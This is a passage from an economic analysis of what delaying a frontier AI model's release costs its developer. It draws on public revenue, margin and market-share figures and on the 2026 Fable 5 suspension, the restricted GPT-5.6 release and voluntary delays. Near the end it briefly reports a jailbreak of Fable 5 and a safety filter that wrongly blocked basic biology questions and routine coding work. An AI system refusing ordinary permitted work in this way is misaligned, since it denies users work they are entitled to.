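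Drug research also shows how people can overestimate the cost of delay. For about thirty years, people in the industry put a day's delay at $4 million to $5 million in lost sales. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, traced the figure to two estimates from 1993 that had divided the yearly sales of a typical blockbuster drug by 365. They found that 645 drugs launched since 2000 averaged about $800,000 each in daily sales. Treating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's peak revenue as typical of a frontier model would be a similar mistake.

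The method behind the new drug figure would not work for AI models either. Smith and colleagues divide a drug's total sales by the number of days since its launch, which treats every day as equally valuable. For the invented model, which earns $824 million over 69 weeks of service, this method gives $12 million a week. The calendar formula gives $56 million a week because a delay removes the highest-earning weeks, not average ones.

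#### What the extra time buys

A delay costs less if the product improves in the meantime. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, studied products such as software and computers, which have to earn their money before a fixed date. In their model, each extra day of development loses a day of sales but improves the product. They found that the fastest release is not always the most profitable, especially if the potential market is large and the product being replaced still has a high margin.

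In the calendar formula, a model that improved as fast as the frontier during the delay would still enter at the top of the curve. The delay's only cost would then be discounting, as under age decay. Safety work does not usually produce this improvement, because most of it is testing that does not change the model's capability. The exception is further training that also makes the model more useful or reliable.

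Cohen and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which companies that shipped a product six months late lost an average of 33 percent of its after-tax profit. At a decay rate of 0.07 a week and market growth of one log unit a year, a frontier model released six months late would lose 73 percent of its lifetime revenue.

Stock prices offer a measure of what a delay costs the whole company. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* examined 101 firms that announced such delays and found that their market value fell by 5.25 percent on average. Part of that fall may reflect investors' concern that the firm will miss later release dates too, rather than the sales lost to the announced delay.

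## Finding the revenue that is at stake

The delay formulas start from what a model earns when it goes on sale, but developers report revenue for the whole company. Getting from one to the other takes four steps, and the first three are a multiplication:

weekly profit at stake = company revenue × new model's share of sales × (1 − displaced fraction) × gross margin

The displaced fraction is the share of the new model's sales that replace sales of the developer's older models to the same customers. The fourth step corrects for computing capacity, because a developer whose chips are all in use loses less from a delay than one with idle chips.

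Anthropic in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case. Based on public figures and a 60 percent margin, delaying Fable 5 by a week could have cost Anthropic between $12 million and $95 million in profit. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the displaced fraction, which outsiders cannot observe.

### Company revenue

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quotes Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July.

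Anthropic's later accounts support both run-rates. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes an amended prospectus that lists revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. (Press reports had put the third quarter at $16.8 billion.) A run-rate of $47 billion is $11.75 billion a quarter, and one of $65 billion is $16.25 billion. So $65 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a week, is a sound figure for July.

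OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine than Anthropic's, and the two are not directly comparable. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI records only its share of about 20 cents. The same lost sale would therefore reduce Anthropic's reported revenue by about five times as much, although the difference in what the two companies keep may be much smaller.

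### The new model's share of sales

Ramp, the payments company, estimates spending on each model from the billing data of about 70,000 companies that use its cards. In the July breakdown that Willison reproduces, Opus 4.8 led with 28.0 percent of spending, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3 percent and Fable 5 with 8.0 percent. Eight percent of $1.25 billion a week is $100 million.

It is unclear what total the 8.0 percent is a share of. Willison calls the list a breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models, but its ten entries add up to only 63 percent. Other Anthropic models are unlikely to account for the rest, because the tenth model has only 0.7 percent and it would take more than fifty models with smaller shares to fill the gap. The missing 37 percent could be Anthropic spending that Ramp cannot assign to a model, such as subscriptions. It could also be spending on other companies' models,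 in which case Fable 5's share of Anthropic's sales would be 8.0 out of 63, or 12.7 percent, which would be $159 million a week.

Tunguz quoted the other Ramp figure for Fable 5, which is 11 percent of Anthropic spending. It falls between the two and gives $138 million. An estimate should give the full range until someone confirms the denominator.

July is at least a fair month to use, because Fable 5 was on sale throughout, after its suspension in June, and its closest substitute, Opus 5, arrived only on 24 July. But Ramp's customers may not be typical. Large companies that pay Anthropic by invoice under negotiated contracts may not show up in card data, and they could use the most expensive model more or less than others do.

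Skipping this step would wrongly credit the new model with all of the company's growth. Between May and July, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $18 billion, which is about $350 million more revenue each week. Even if all spending on Fable 5 had been new revenue, the model would account for only 29 to 46 percent of that increase.

### Sales the older models would have made

If Fable 5 had come out a week later, many of its customers would have spent that week using Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have lost only the difference in revenue between the two models.

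In the plain logit model, the displaced fraction equals the developer's share of the market before the launch. Anthropic's share of revenue on OpenRouter has been between one third and two thirds, so one half is a reasonable starting value. Loyal customers, like those who moved from older Sonnets to newer ones, raise the displaced fraction, perhaps well above one half.

Zhang and colleagues attribute to a developer's own newer versions between a tenth and a third of the share that an old version loses. This is different from the fraction of the new model's sales that is displaced from the old model. Suppose an old model loses $30 million a week, $20 million to rivals and $10 million to the developer's new model. If the new model earns $12 million a week in total, five sixths of its sales are displaced from the old model, even though it took only a third of what the old model lost.

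The price difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 limits how much of Fable's revenue the older model could have replaced. Fable cost twice as much per token, so even if every customer had stayed with Anthropic and used the same number of tokens, Opus would have replaced only half of the revenue. For 80 percent of the revenue to be displaced, customers would have to buy 60 percent more tokens of Opus than they bought of Fable. Some would buy more, either because they spend a fixed budget each month or because a weaker model needs more attempts at a hard job. But a displaced fraction of 80 percent is near the top of the plausible range for a model that launches at a premium.

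Delaying a release can instead increase revenue when the new model is priced below its predecessor. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions", together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5 percent of the third quarter's revenue. A customer who moves to a cheaper version and uses it no more than the old one pays the developer less, so the developer earns more from that customer by postponing the price cut.

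#### Comparing company revenue before and after a launch

Another way to estimate incremental revenue is to look at the whole company's revenue around the launch, which already reflects any sales that the older models lost. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35 percent between the start of July and late August 2026, to more than $40 billion, and the Financial Times, in a story Willison quotes, credits the launch of GPT-5.6. The rise is worth about $200 million a week, but some of it would have happened without the launch. If OpenAI's revenue had kept growing at 1.1 log points a year, the rate that Zhang and colleagues estimate, it would have risen about 17 percent in those seven or eight weeks. The new models would then account for roughly $100 million a week. The Financial Times describes OpenAI's start to the year as sluggish, so the underlying growth may have been slower and GPT-5.6's contribution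 larger.

The same method doesn't work for Anthropic. If underlying growth was 1.5 log points a year, Fable 5 could account for about $90 million a week of the rise from $47 billion to $65 billion. But between the first and third quarters Anthropic's revenue grew by about 2.5 log points a year, and at that rate it would have passed $70 billion by July without Fable 5. The model's contribution would then be negative, which is absurd. A before-and-after comparison works only if the launch's effect is large compared with the uncertainty about the trend, and at a fast-growing company it rarely is.

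FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), written while Fable 5 was off sale, left its central forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, on the grounds that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models. This fits a high displaced fraction, but a forecast for the following May is weak evidence about sales lost in June.

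### Gross margin

Published margins for the two companies run from 30 to 85 percent, largely because they count different costs.

| Company and period | Margin | Costs subtracted from revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | Serving customers |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 44% | Inferred from computing data before the filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 42% | All computing, including research |
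| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | 30% | Serving paying and free users |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | 66% | Serving paying users only |

The 85 percent margin comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and a cost of $2.4 billion for the tokens customers used. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives the same margin. Shortly before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had put the margin at about 44 percent.

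Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its revenue was 1.72 times that amount. Subtracting all computing costs therefore also leaves a figure in the forties, about 42% of revenue. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the spending includes more than serving customers. Delaying a release by a week does not reduce spending on research computing, so that spending should not be subtracted from lost revenue when calculating the cost of the delay.

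Free users raise the same problem at OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues estimate a gross margin of about 30 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 25 to 45 percent. They also cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on serving paying users and nearly as much on free ones. A delay hardly changes the cost of serving free users, so the margin on sales lost to a delay is better calculated from the cost of serving paying users alone. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that margin is 66 percent. OpenAI also pays about a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier, under a deal whose exact terms neither company has confirmed. If Microsoft's share applies to the lost sales too, OpenAI would have kept about 46 percent of them.

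Operating margins, such as the adjusted 15 percent that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, are too low for this purpose. They subtract salaries and office costs, which the developer pays whether or not the model is on sale.

Margins also go out of date fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. Its cost of serving customers rose 135 percent over the following year, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in that half, which left a margin of about 12 percent. Estimating the cost of a delay in mid-2026 with the margin from a year earlier would have given an answer that was wrong by a factor of seven.

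The example uses a cautious margin of 60 percent. The 85 percent figure may not account for the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Anthropic's models. It is also an average over all of Anthropic's computing, some of which costs far more than the rest. A 60 percent margin allows for serving costs 2.7 times as high as an 85 percent margin implies.

### The result for Fable 5

The table shows the profit, in millions of dollars, that Anthropic would have lost by releasing Fable 5 a week later, at a 60 percent margin.

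| Displaced from older models | Fable 5 sells $100 million a week | Fable 5 sells $159 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 95 |
| Half | 30 | 48 |
| 80 percent | 12 | 19 |

The largest figure is eight times the smallest, and the same public data could support either. Both are far below the $1.25 billion that Anthropic took in each week.

The top row is an upper limit because it assumes that none of Fable 5's customers would have bought anything else from Anthropic instead, and most of them probably were Anthropic customers already. The middle row, $30 million to $48 million a week, is the most likely of the three, given the price difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. At the prospectus margin of 85 percent, it would be $43 million to $67 million a week.

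The table probably understates the loss because it applies the same profit margin to both models. At that margin, $100 million of Fable 5 revenue costs $40 million to serve. If Opus 4.8 needs as much computing per token, the same number of tokens from Opus would bring in $50 million and also cost $40 million. Anthropic's profit would then fall from $60 million to $10 million, a loss of $50 million rather than the table's $30 million. More expensive models usually take more computing to run, so the actual loss is probably between $30 million and $50 million.

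### Whether a model earns back its cost

Ball's argument was about recouping development costs, and whether a model recoups them depends largely on its margin. Sevilla and colleagues set $5 billion of research against GPT-5's four months as flagship. OpenAI would have needed a margin of 82 percent on its $6.1 billion of revenue to cover that. Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was slightly higher, so a model that sold like GPT-5 at that margin would just have covered the $5 billion.

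The research cost assigned to one model depends partly on what one chooses to count. Sevilla and colleagues counted only research done between the release of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5 in August. They note that one could also include work on earlier reasoning models or failed experiments, and that research for GPT-5 probably helps its successors too. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in all of 2025. Including earlier research raises the cost assigned to the model, so four months of sales would cover a smaller share of it.

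Their figures also set an upper limit on what a short delay could have cost OpenAI in direct sales. The company's total sales averaged about $336 million a week during GPT-5's 127 days as flagship. At the 66 percent margin on paying users, that is $220 million of profit a week. Delaying GPT-5 alone by a week would have cost less, because most subscribers would have kept paying while they waited. A delay could have cost more only if it also held up later models.

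### When computing capacity is short

The calculation so far assumes that a developer buys computing as needed and avoids the cost of supplying any sale it loses. Developers often have too little or too much computing, and the answer changes in both cases.

Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5 billion, about half of its total computing bill, on short-term capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what it gets under multi-year deals. A company that pays a premium for extra chips probably has no idle ones.

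If all of a developer's chips are busy, it can serve a new model only by serving less of its older ones. Delaying the new model lets the developer use those chips to sell more of the older models, provided there is enough unmet demand. The delay then costs only the difference between what the chips would earn serving the new model and what they earn serving the older ones. Because the chips cost the same either way, this difference replaces the displaced fraction and the margin in the calculation.

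The revenue at stake depends on how much computing each model needs per token, as well as on the difference in price. Suppose a set of chips would earn $100 million a week serving Fable 5. Opus 4.8 sells for half the price, so if it needs just as much computing per token, the same chips earn $50 million a week serving it, and each week of delay costs $50 million. If Opus needs 60 percent as much computing, the chips produce 1.67 times as many tokens and earn $83 million, so a week of delay costs $17 million. If Opus needs half as much, the chips earn the same with either model and the delay costs nothing. Developers do not publish how much computing each model takes per token, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closest.

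A delay costs more when the developer has spare computing capacity. Anthropic has about $630 billion in contracts with computing suppliers, and 70 percent of that is non-cancellable (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If a developer has already paid for chips that it cannot use for anything else, a lost sale saves it nothing, and the full revenue counts as lost profit. If half of Fable 5's $100 million in weekly revenue is displaced, the weekly loss rises from $30 million to $50 million. Researchers can usually find a use for idle chips, which recovers part of the loss, though the benefit does not appear in the sales figures.

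The same delay could cost Anthropic more in a few years than it would have in 2026. The company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If this capacity arrives faster than demand grows, Anthropic will have spare chips that a new model could put to use, so each week of delay will cost more.

### Contracts and subscriptions

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from business customers who pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. A late model puts this revenue at risk soonest.

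Anthropic has been trying to move these customers to multi-year deals, in which they commit to a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. The minimum postpones the loss from a delayed release. A customer who has committed to $1 million a month and normally spends $1.3 million can move at most $300,000 a month to a rival before the contract ends. After that, a customer who has found a better model elsewhere may sign with its developer for several years, so the loss can last much longer than the release delay that caused it.

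These deals still covered little of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026. By the end of June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future services, which is less than nine weeks of revenue at July's rate. Spread over two years, that amount would be about $100 million a week, or 8 percent of weekly revenue at July's rate.

Subscription revenue responds even more slowly, because a delay affects only sign-ups, upgrades and cancellations. If a new model would lead a customer to move from a $20 monthly plan to a $100 one, releasing it a week late costs the developer about $18 for that customer. The estimates for Fable 5 are somewhat too high because they apply its share of card spending to all of Anthropic's revenue, as if subscription income responded like metered use.

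### What developers have told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, for shares priced on 18 November 2026, is the fullest account so far of how a frontier developer makes money. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so the nearest substitute is its audited statement for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The revenue matches the $13.1 billion that Sevilla and colleagues used.

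Anthropic tells investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its computing commitments and that it expects growth to slow over time and fluctuate, so a late model could hurt the company. But Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore accept some lost revenue for safety, though the duty to balance these interests sets no amount.

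Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow development only if the rest of the industry also slows. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones. By that account, falling behind on later models is a greater commercial danger than releasing one model late, which agrees with the finding that a pipeline slip costs far more.

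A calculation of lost sales also leaves out the losses that a delay could prevent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If more testing makes such an incident less likely, it reduces the developer's expected uninsured loss, and the net cost of the delay is smaller than the profit given up.

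## Checking the estimate against delays that happened

At July's sales, each week without Fable 5 would have cost Anthropic roughly $30 million to $50 million in profit. The company went without the model for more than two weeks in June, so its revenue provides a check on that estimate. Three other releases since mid-2025 also came out later than they might have.

| Release | Who decided on the delay | Dates | Length |
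|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight models | OpenAI | Mid-July to 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April to 9 June 2026 | About 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 18 and a half days |
| GPT-5.6 | US government | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days |

As far as public figures show, both companies' revenue kept growing through the three delays of 2026. Revenue was growing so fast that it would have kept rising even with the estimated losses, so its growth is weak evidence of what the delays cost.

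### Fable 5's suspension

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected customers. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that queried Fable 5 that evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

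The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The gap was about 2.6 weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds it down to two weeks, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, rounds it up to three. Customers who buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer.

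Much of the suspension fell in a period when subscribers were not due to pay extra for the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, that period was to run through 22 June, after which they would need to buy usage credits. Anthropic later extended their full access to 12 July, so it started charging them about three weeks later than planned. API customers had paid from the first day.

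If half of Fable 5's sales replaced sales of older models, Anthropic lost $50 million to $80 million of revenue a week, or $130 million to $210 million over the whole suspension. The total is between 1 and 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue.

The only public statement about the actual effect is in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, the Financial Times story that Willison quotes for Anthropic's run-rates. It reports that revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and has since rebounded, but gives no figure for the hit.

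Revenue itself probably still rose that month. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists run-rates announced by Anthropic of more than $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. If the run-rate averaged $35 billion in April, April and May together brought in about $6.8 billion. That leaves about $4.7 billion of the quarter's revenue for June, compared with $3.9 billion in May. The April average is a guess, and these figures are too coarse to confirm or rule out a dip in the growth rate.

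### Why growth does not show that the delay was free

Between May and July, Anthropic's weekly revenue rose from about $900 million to $1.25 billion, or about $40 million each week. Losing $50 million to $80 million a week would have set the company back by one or two weeks of that growth, so its monthly revenue would still have risen.

Part of the loss would also have come later. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three and a half days, before most customers had time to move their work to it. They then moved in July and August, when Anthropic's revenue was already growing again, instead of in June and July.

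Comparing the months before and after the model's return does not help either, because taken at face value it would imply that selling the model slowed Anthropic's growth. At a run-rate of $65 billion, July brought in about $5.4 billion. August and September must then have averaged about $5.8 billion, only 7 percent more than July, to reach the $17.0 billion that Anthropic reported for the quarter. Revenue therefore grew more slowly with Fable 5 on sale than over the months that included the suspension.

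The more likely explanation is that other things changed at the same time. Mowshowitz mentions customers' dislike of several Opus models, problems with data retention on Fable, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Profit is no better a guide, since Nolan reports an operating profit of $974 million in the quarter with the suspension and an operating loss in the next quarter, which was mainly due to expensive short-term computing.

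The size of any shortfall in June also depends on how fast Anthropic would otherwise have grown, and there was no steady trend to extrapolate from. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* calls the acceleration in AI revenue in 2026 "simply astonishing" and suggests that it may be a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough for wide use in late 2025.

### Where Fable 5's customers went

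Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, including Opus 4.8, which had been its best generally available model until three days before the order. Most Fable 5 users probably went back to Opus 4.8, since they had used Fable 5 for only a few days and switching back required no new contract or approval.

Some of the demand may have gone elsewhere. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's token traffic shrank in June while the share of Z.ai's GLM models grew. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the middle of the suspension, and a cheap new open-weight model would have attracted customers anyway. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* cites reports that the export controls gave the French developer Mistral a chance to win customers, because they can run its open-weight models themselves, but the article gives no sales figures.

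Customers returned to Fable 5 in July, when it took 8 percent of spending in Ramp's breakdown. By late August, its share had stalled at 11 percent of what companies spent on Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). The share may be lower at the average company because, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the businesses in Ramp's data on Fable usage are somewhat more technical than its usual sample.

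Spending totals don't show whether the suspension caused the stall. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus, and Opus 5 launched in late July and soon overtook it in business spending. Fable 5 also had a new safety filter, which FutureSearch says blocks the reported jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter sends some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that it also caught basic biology questions and routine coding work, and Anthropic acknowledged that some ordinary coding tasks would go to Opus. A customer who gave up on Fable 5 in July may have left because of the filter, the price or the interruption.

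Anthropic does not seem to have lost many customers. In August, 43.8 percent of US businesses paid for its subscriptions or tokens, 0.34 percentage points more than in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. A business that halved its spending still counts as a customer, so this share doesn't measure how much customers bought.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a financial model of Anthropic before the order and updated it on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still off sale. The ranges in the table are 80 percent intervals. "IPO" refers to Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public.

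| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, May 2027 | $93 billion (58 to 145) | $93 billion (58 to 149) |
| Annualized revenue of Claude Code, May 2027 | $20 billion (7.5 to 45) | $21 billion (11.5 to 42) |
| IPO date | 20 December 2026 (September 2026 to May 2027) | 15 December 2026 (September 2026 to April 2028) |
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
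| Market value 90 days after the IPO | $1.05 trillion (0.75 to 1.60) | $1.09 trillion (0.63 to 1.84) |

The damage was in the tails, where a very late IPO and a much lower valuation became more likely. FutureSearch attributes the later dates to disclosure rather than lost demand, since Anthropic would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product. (It attributes the slightly higher median valuation to the strong debut of SpaceX's shares.)

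The unchanged $93 billion forecast is weak evidence about sales lost in June, because under calendar decay a short interruption barely affects revenue eleven months later. Even a lasting loss of 1 percent would be under $1 billion, which would be hard to detect in a forecast whose range is about $90 billion wide.

By leaving its forecast at $93 billion, FutureSearch in effect assumed that Anthropic's later models would arrive on time. If the order had pushed them all back by 2.6 weeks, Anthropic's share would have been about 10 percent lower at first and, at the catch-up rate of 0.6 log points a year, still about 6 percent lower in May 2027. The forecast would then have dropped to about $87 billion. The assumption looks reasonable, since Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, but nobody outside the company knows when it had planned to release that model.

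FutureSearch also argued that Fable 5's benchmark scores "do not expire" while the model is suspended. The scores stay the same, but customers compare models, and rivals kept releasing new ones.

After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch reran the forecasts. The low end of the valuation range recovered from about $627 billion to $720 billion, and the late end of the range for the IPO date moved back into 2027. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast made during the suspension. That suggests the order did not delay the IPO for long, if at all.

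The investors faced a risk because the government could withdraw a model already on sale. A developer that spends two more weeks testing its own model creates no comparable risk, so an estimate of the cost of safety testing should exclude the valuation figures.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 but at first gave it only to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It put all three versions on general sale on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

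The 13 days between those dates only approximate the delay. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, though less severely, so some customers might have waited anyway. But OpenAI had also been showing the model to the government for a month before the announcement, and may have been ready to sell it sooner. OpenAI planned to use the preview period to continue outside testing and make its filters block fewer legitimate requests, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

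OpenAI's weekly revenue grew by $200 million between the start of July and late August, which raised its annual run-rate by 35 percent, from about $29.6 billion to $40 billion.

Quarterly figures support those run-rates. Sacra estimates OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and The Information reports $10 billion in the third (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). The second quarter's revenue annualizes to about $27 billion and the third's to $40 billion.

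The $200 million a week is an upper bound on what GPT-5.6 added, because it attributes all of OpenAI's growth to the launch. Revenue had grown by about 17.5 percent between the first two quarters. At that pace, it would have risen by another 9 or 10 percent in the seven or eight weeks after the start of July, leaving about $145 million a week attributable to everything new. Using the faster trend that Zhang and colleagues estimate for OpenAI reduces that to about $100 million.

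Quartz (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, credited the growth to GPT-5.6 and two other products, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. Their effects overlap because a better model makes a coding tool more useful, so it would be wrong to credit GPT-5.6 with a third of the increase. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* reports that OpenAI also cut the prices of some models to win cost-conscious customers.

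The bound would not hold if OpenAI's revenue would have fallen without the launch, for example because customers were about to leave for Fable 5. The launch would then have prevented a loss as well as producing the increase. A sudden fall seems unlikely, since OpenAI was growing before July, though slowly.

At $200 million a week, a 13-day delay would have cost at most about $370 million in revenue. At $100 million to $145 million a week, the loss would be $190 million to $270 million in revenue, or $120 million to $180 million in profit at OpenAI's 66 percent margin on paying users. Nobody has observed the loss itself, so these figures are estimates based on what happened after the launch.

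Sacra's figures also support the view that a late model hurts business sales more than subscriptions. OpenAI's run-rate from enterprise customers rose 50 percent between the start of the quarter and mid-August. If those customers made up half of revenue in early July, the rest, including most consumer subscriptions, grew by only about 20 percent.

#### Two delays at once

GPT-5.6 was released publicly eight days after Fable 5's return, and Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) predicted that the two models would intensify competition. Each company's delay therefore reduced the cost of the other company's delay.

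Fable 5 was on sale for about eleven and a half days before GPT-5.6 arrived, three and a half in June and eight in July. Without either intervention, and with an OpenAI launch on 26 June, it would have been on sale for seventeen days before GPT-5.6. If the government had restricted only Anthropic, Fable 5 would have been on sale for less than four days before its strongest new competitor appeared, and many customers who wanted a better model would have found one at OpenAI before Fable 5 came back.

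OpenAI benefited in the same way, because Fable 5 was off sale for the first five days of GPT-5.6's limited preview. A developer that delays alone gets no such benefit, so neither case gives a reliable estimate of how much it would lose.

### Delays that developers chose

In July 2025, OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language models since 2019. On 11 July, a few days before the launch date, chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

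This is a clear example of a developer delaying a model for safety, but it is nearly useless for estimating lost sales because anyone could download and run the models without paying OpenAI. The company may have lost some goodwill or attention to other open-weight developers, but that loss would not appear in revenue figures. OpenAI also released GPT-5 two days later, which would have hidden any small effect on August's sales.

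Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview involved much more money. In April 2026, the company gave the model only to selected partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them. The public got a model of that class two months later, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with extra safeguards.

If Anthropic had been able to sell such a model from April, and it had made up the same share of sales as Fable 5 did in July, with half of it taken from older models, weekly revenue would have been about 4 to 6 percent higher. Over nine weeks, at a run-rate between April's $30 billion and May's $47 billion, that comes to roughly $270 million to $430 million. An addition of that size would have been impossible to spot, because Anthropic's revenue rose by more than half between its April and May announcements.

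But Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models, and Anthropic may have needed part of the two months to build Fable's safeguards, so not all of that time was necessarily delay. The restricted model also stayed in use. Transformer reports that some partners still had it in June, even after the order ended access to Mythos 5. We can't tell how many weeks of sales Anthropic gave up unless we know when a safe public version could have been ready.

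Delays that developers choose are also likely to be cheap. OpenAI had little revenue to lose when it postponed a free model, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while its other models were selling extremely well. A developer with a weaker product line might have decided differently. An average of voluntary delays would therefore understate the cost of a typical delay.

### What a good test would need

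Checking the estimate requires at least weekly sales for each model. These would show whether Fable 5's customers bought Opus 4.8 in June, and so how much of Fable 5's revenue was displaced. A company's total sales cannot show this, however precise the figure.

The second requirement is a comparison group of similar customers whom the delay did not affect. The government created several such groups by accident. About 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again in late June, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5.

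OpenAI could compare the 20 companies with others of similar size whose spending had followed the same trend before 26 June. To use invented figures, if spending rose by 12 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second during those 13 days, early access would account for about 5 percentage points. General growth, price cuts and seasonal changes would affect both groups and largely cancel out. OpenAI would also need to follow both groups for some months, because customers switch slowly and the second group might catch up.

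Unlike OpenAI, Ramp can see what a business pays each developer. If companies without early access spent more on Anthropic's models in the meantime, that extra spending would directly measure what the delay cost OpenAI. But the approved companies were OpenAI's trusted partners, not a random sample, and they probably adopt new models faster than most, so the result would overstate the loss from ordinary customers.

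The delay must also be unrelated to the model's quality. If a developer holds a model back because it performs badly, poor sales afterwards reflect its quality rather than the delay. The order against Fable 5 comes close to meeting this condition, because it came from outside Anthropic on short notice and the company had not planned for it. The new filter makes the comparison less reliable after 1 July, so the cleanest evidence comes from the 18 and a half days of the suspension, when Fable 5 was unavailable and Opus 4.8 had not changed.

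## Costing a safety step of a given length

No delay so far has happened under conditions clean enough to measure its cost, so the cost of a particular test or review has to be calculated from the estimated rates. It depends mostly on how many days the step delays the release and what the developer can still sell in the meantime.

### Work that does not move the release date

If outside testing takes 30 days and runs at the same time as server setup, which takes 21, the testing delays the release by nine days. At a decay of 0.07 a week in a flat market, that delay costs 8.6 percent of the version's lifetime revenue, compared with 26 percent for a full 30-day delay.

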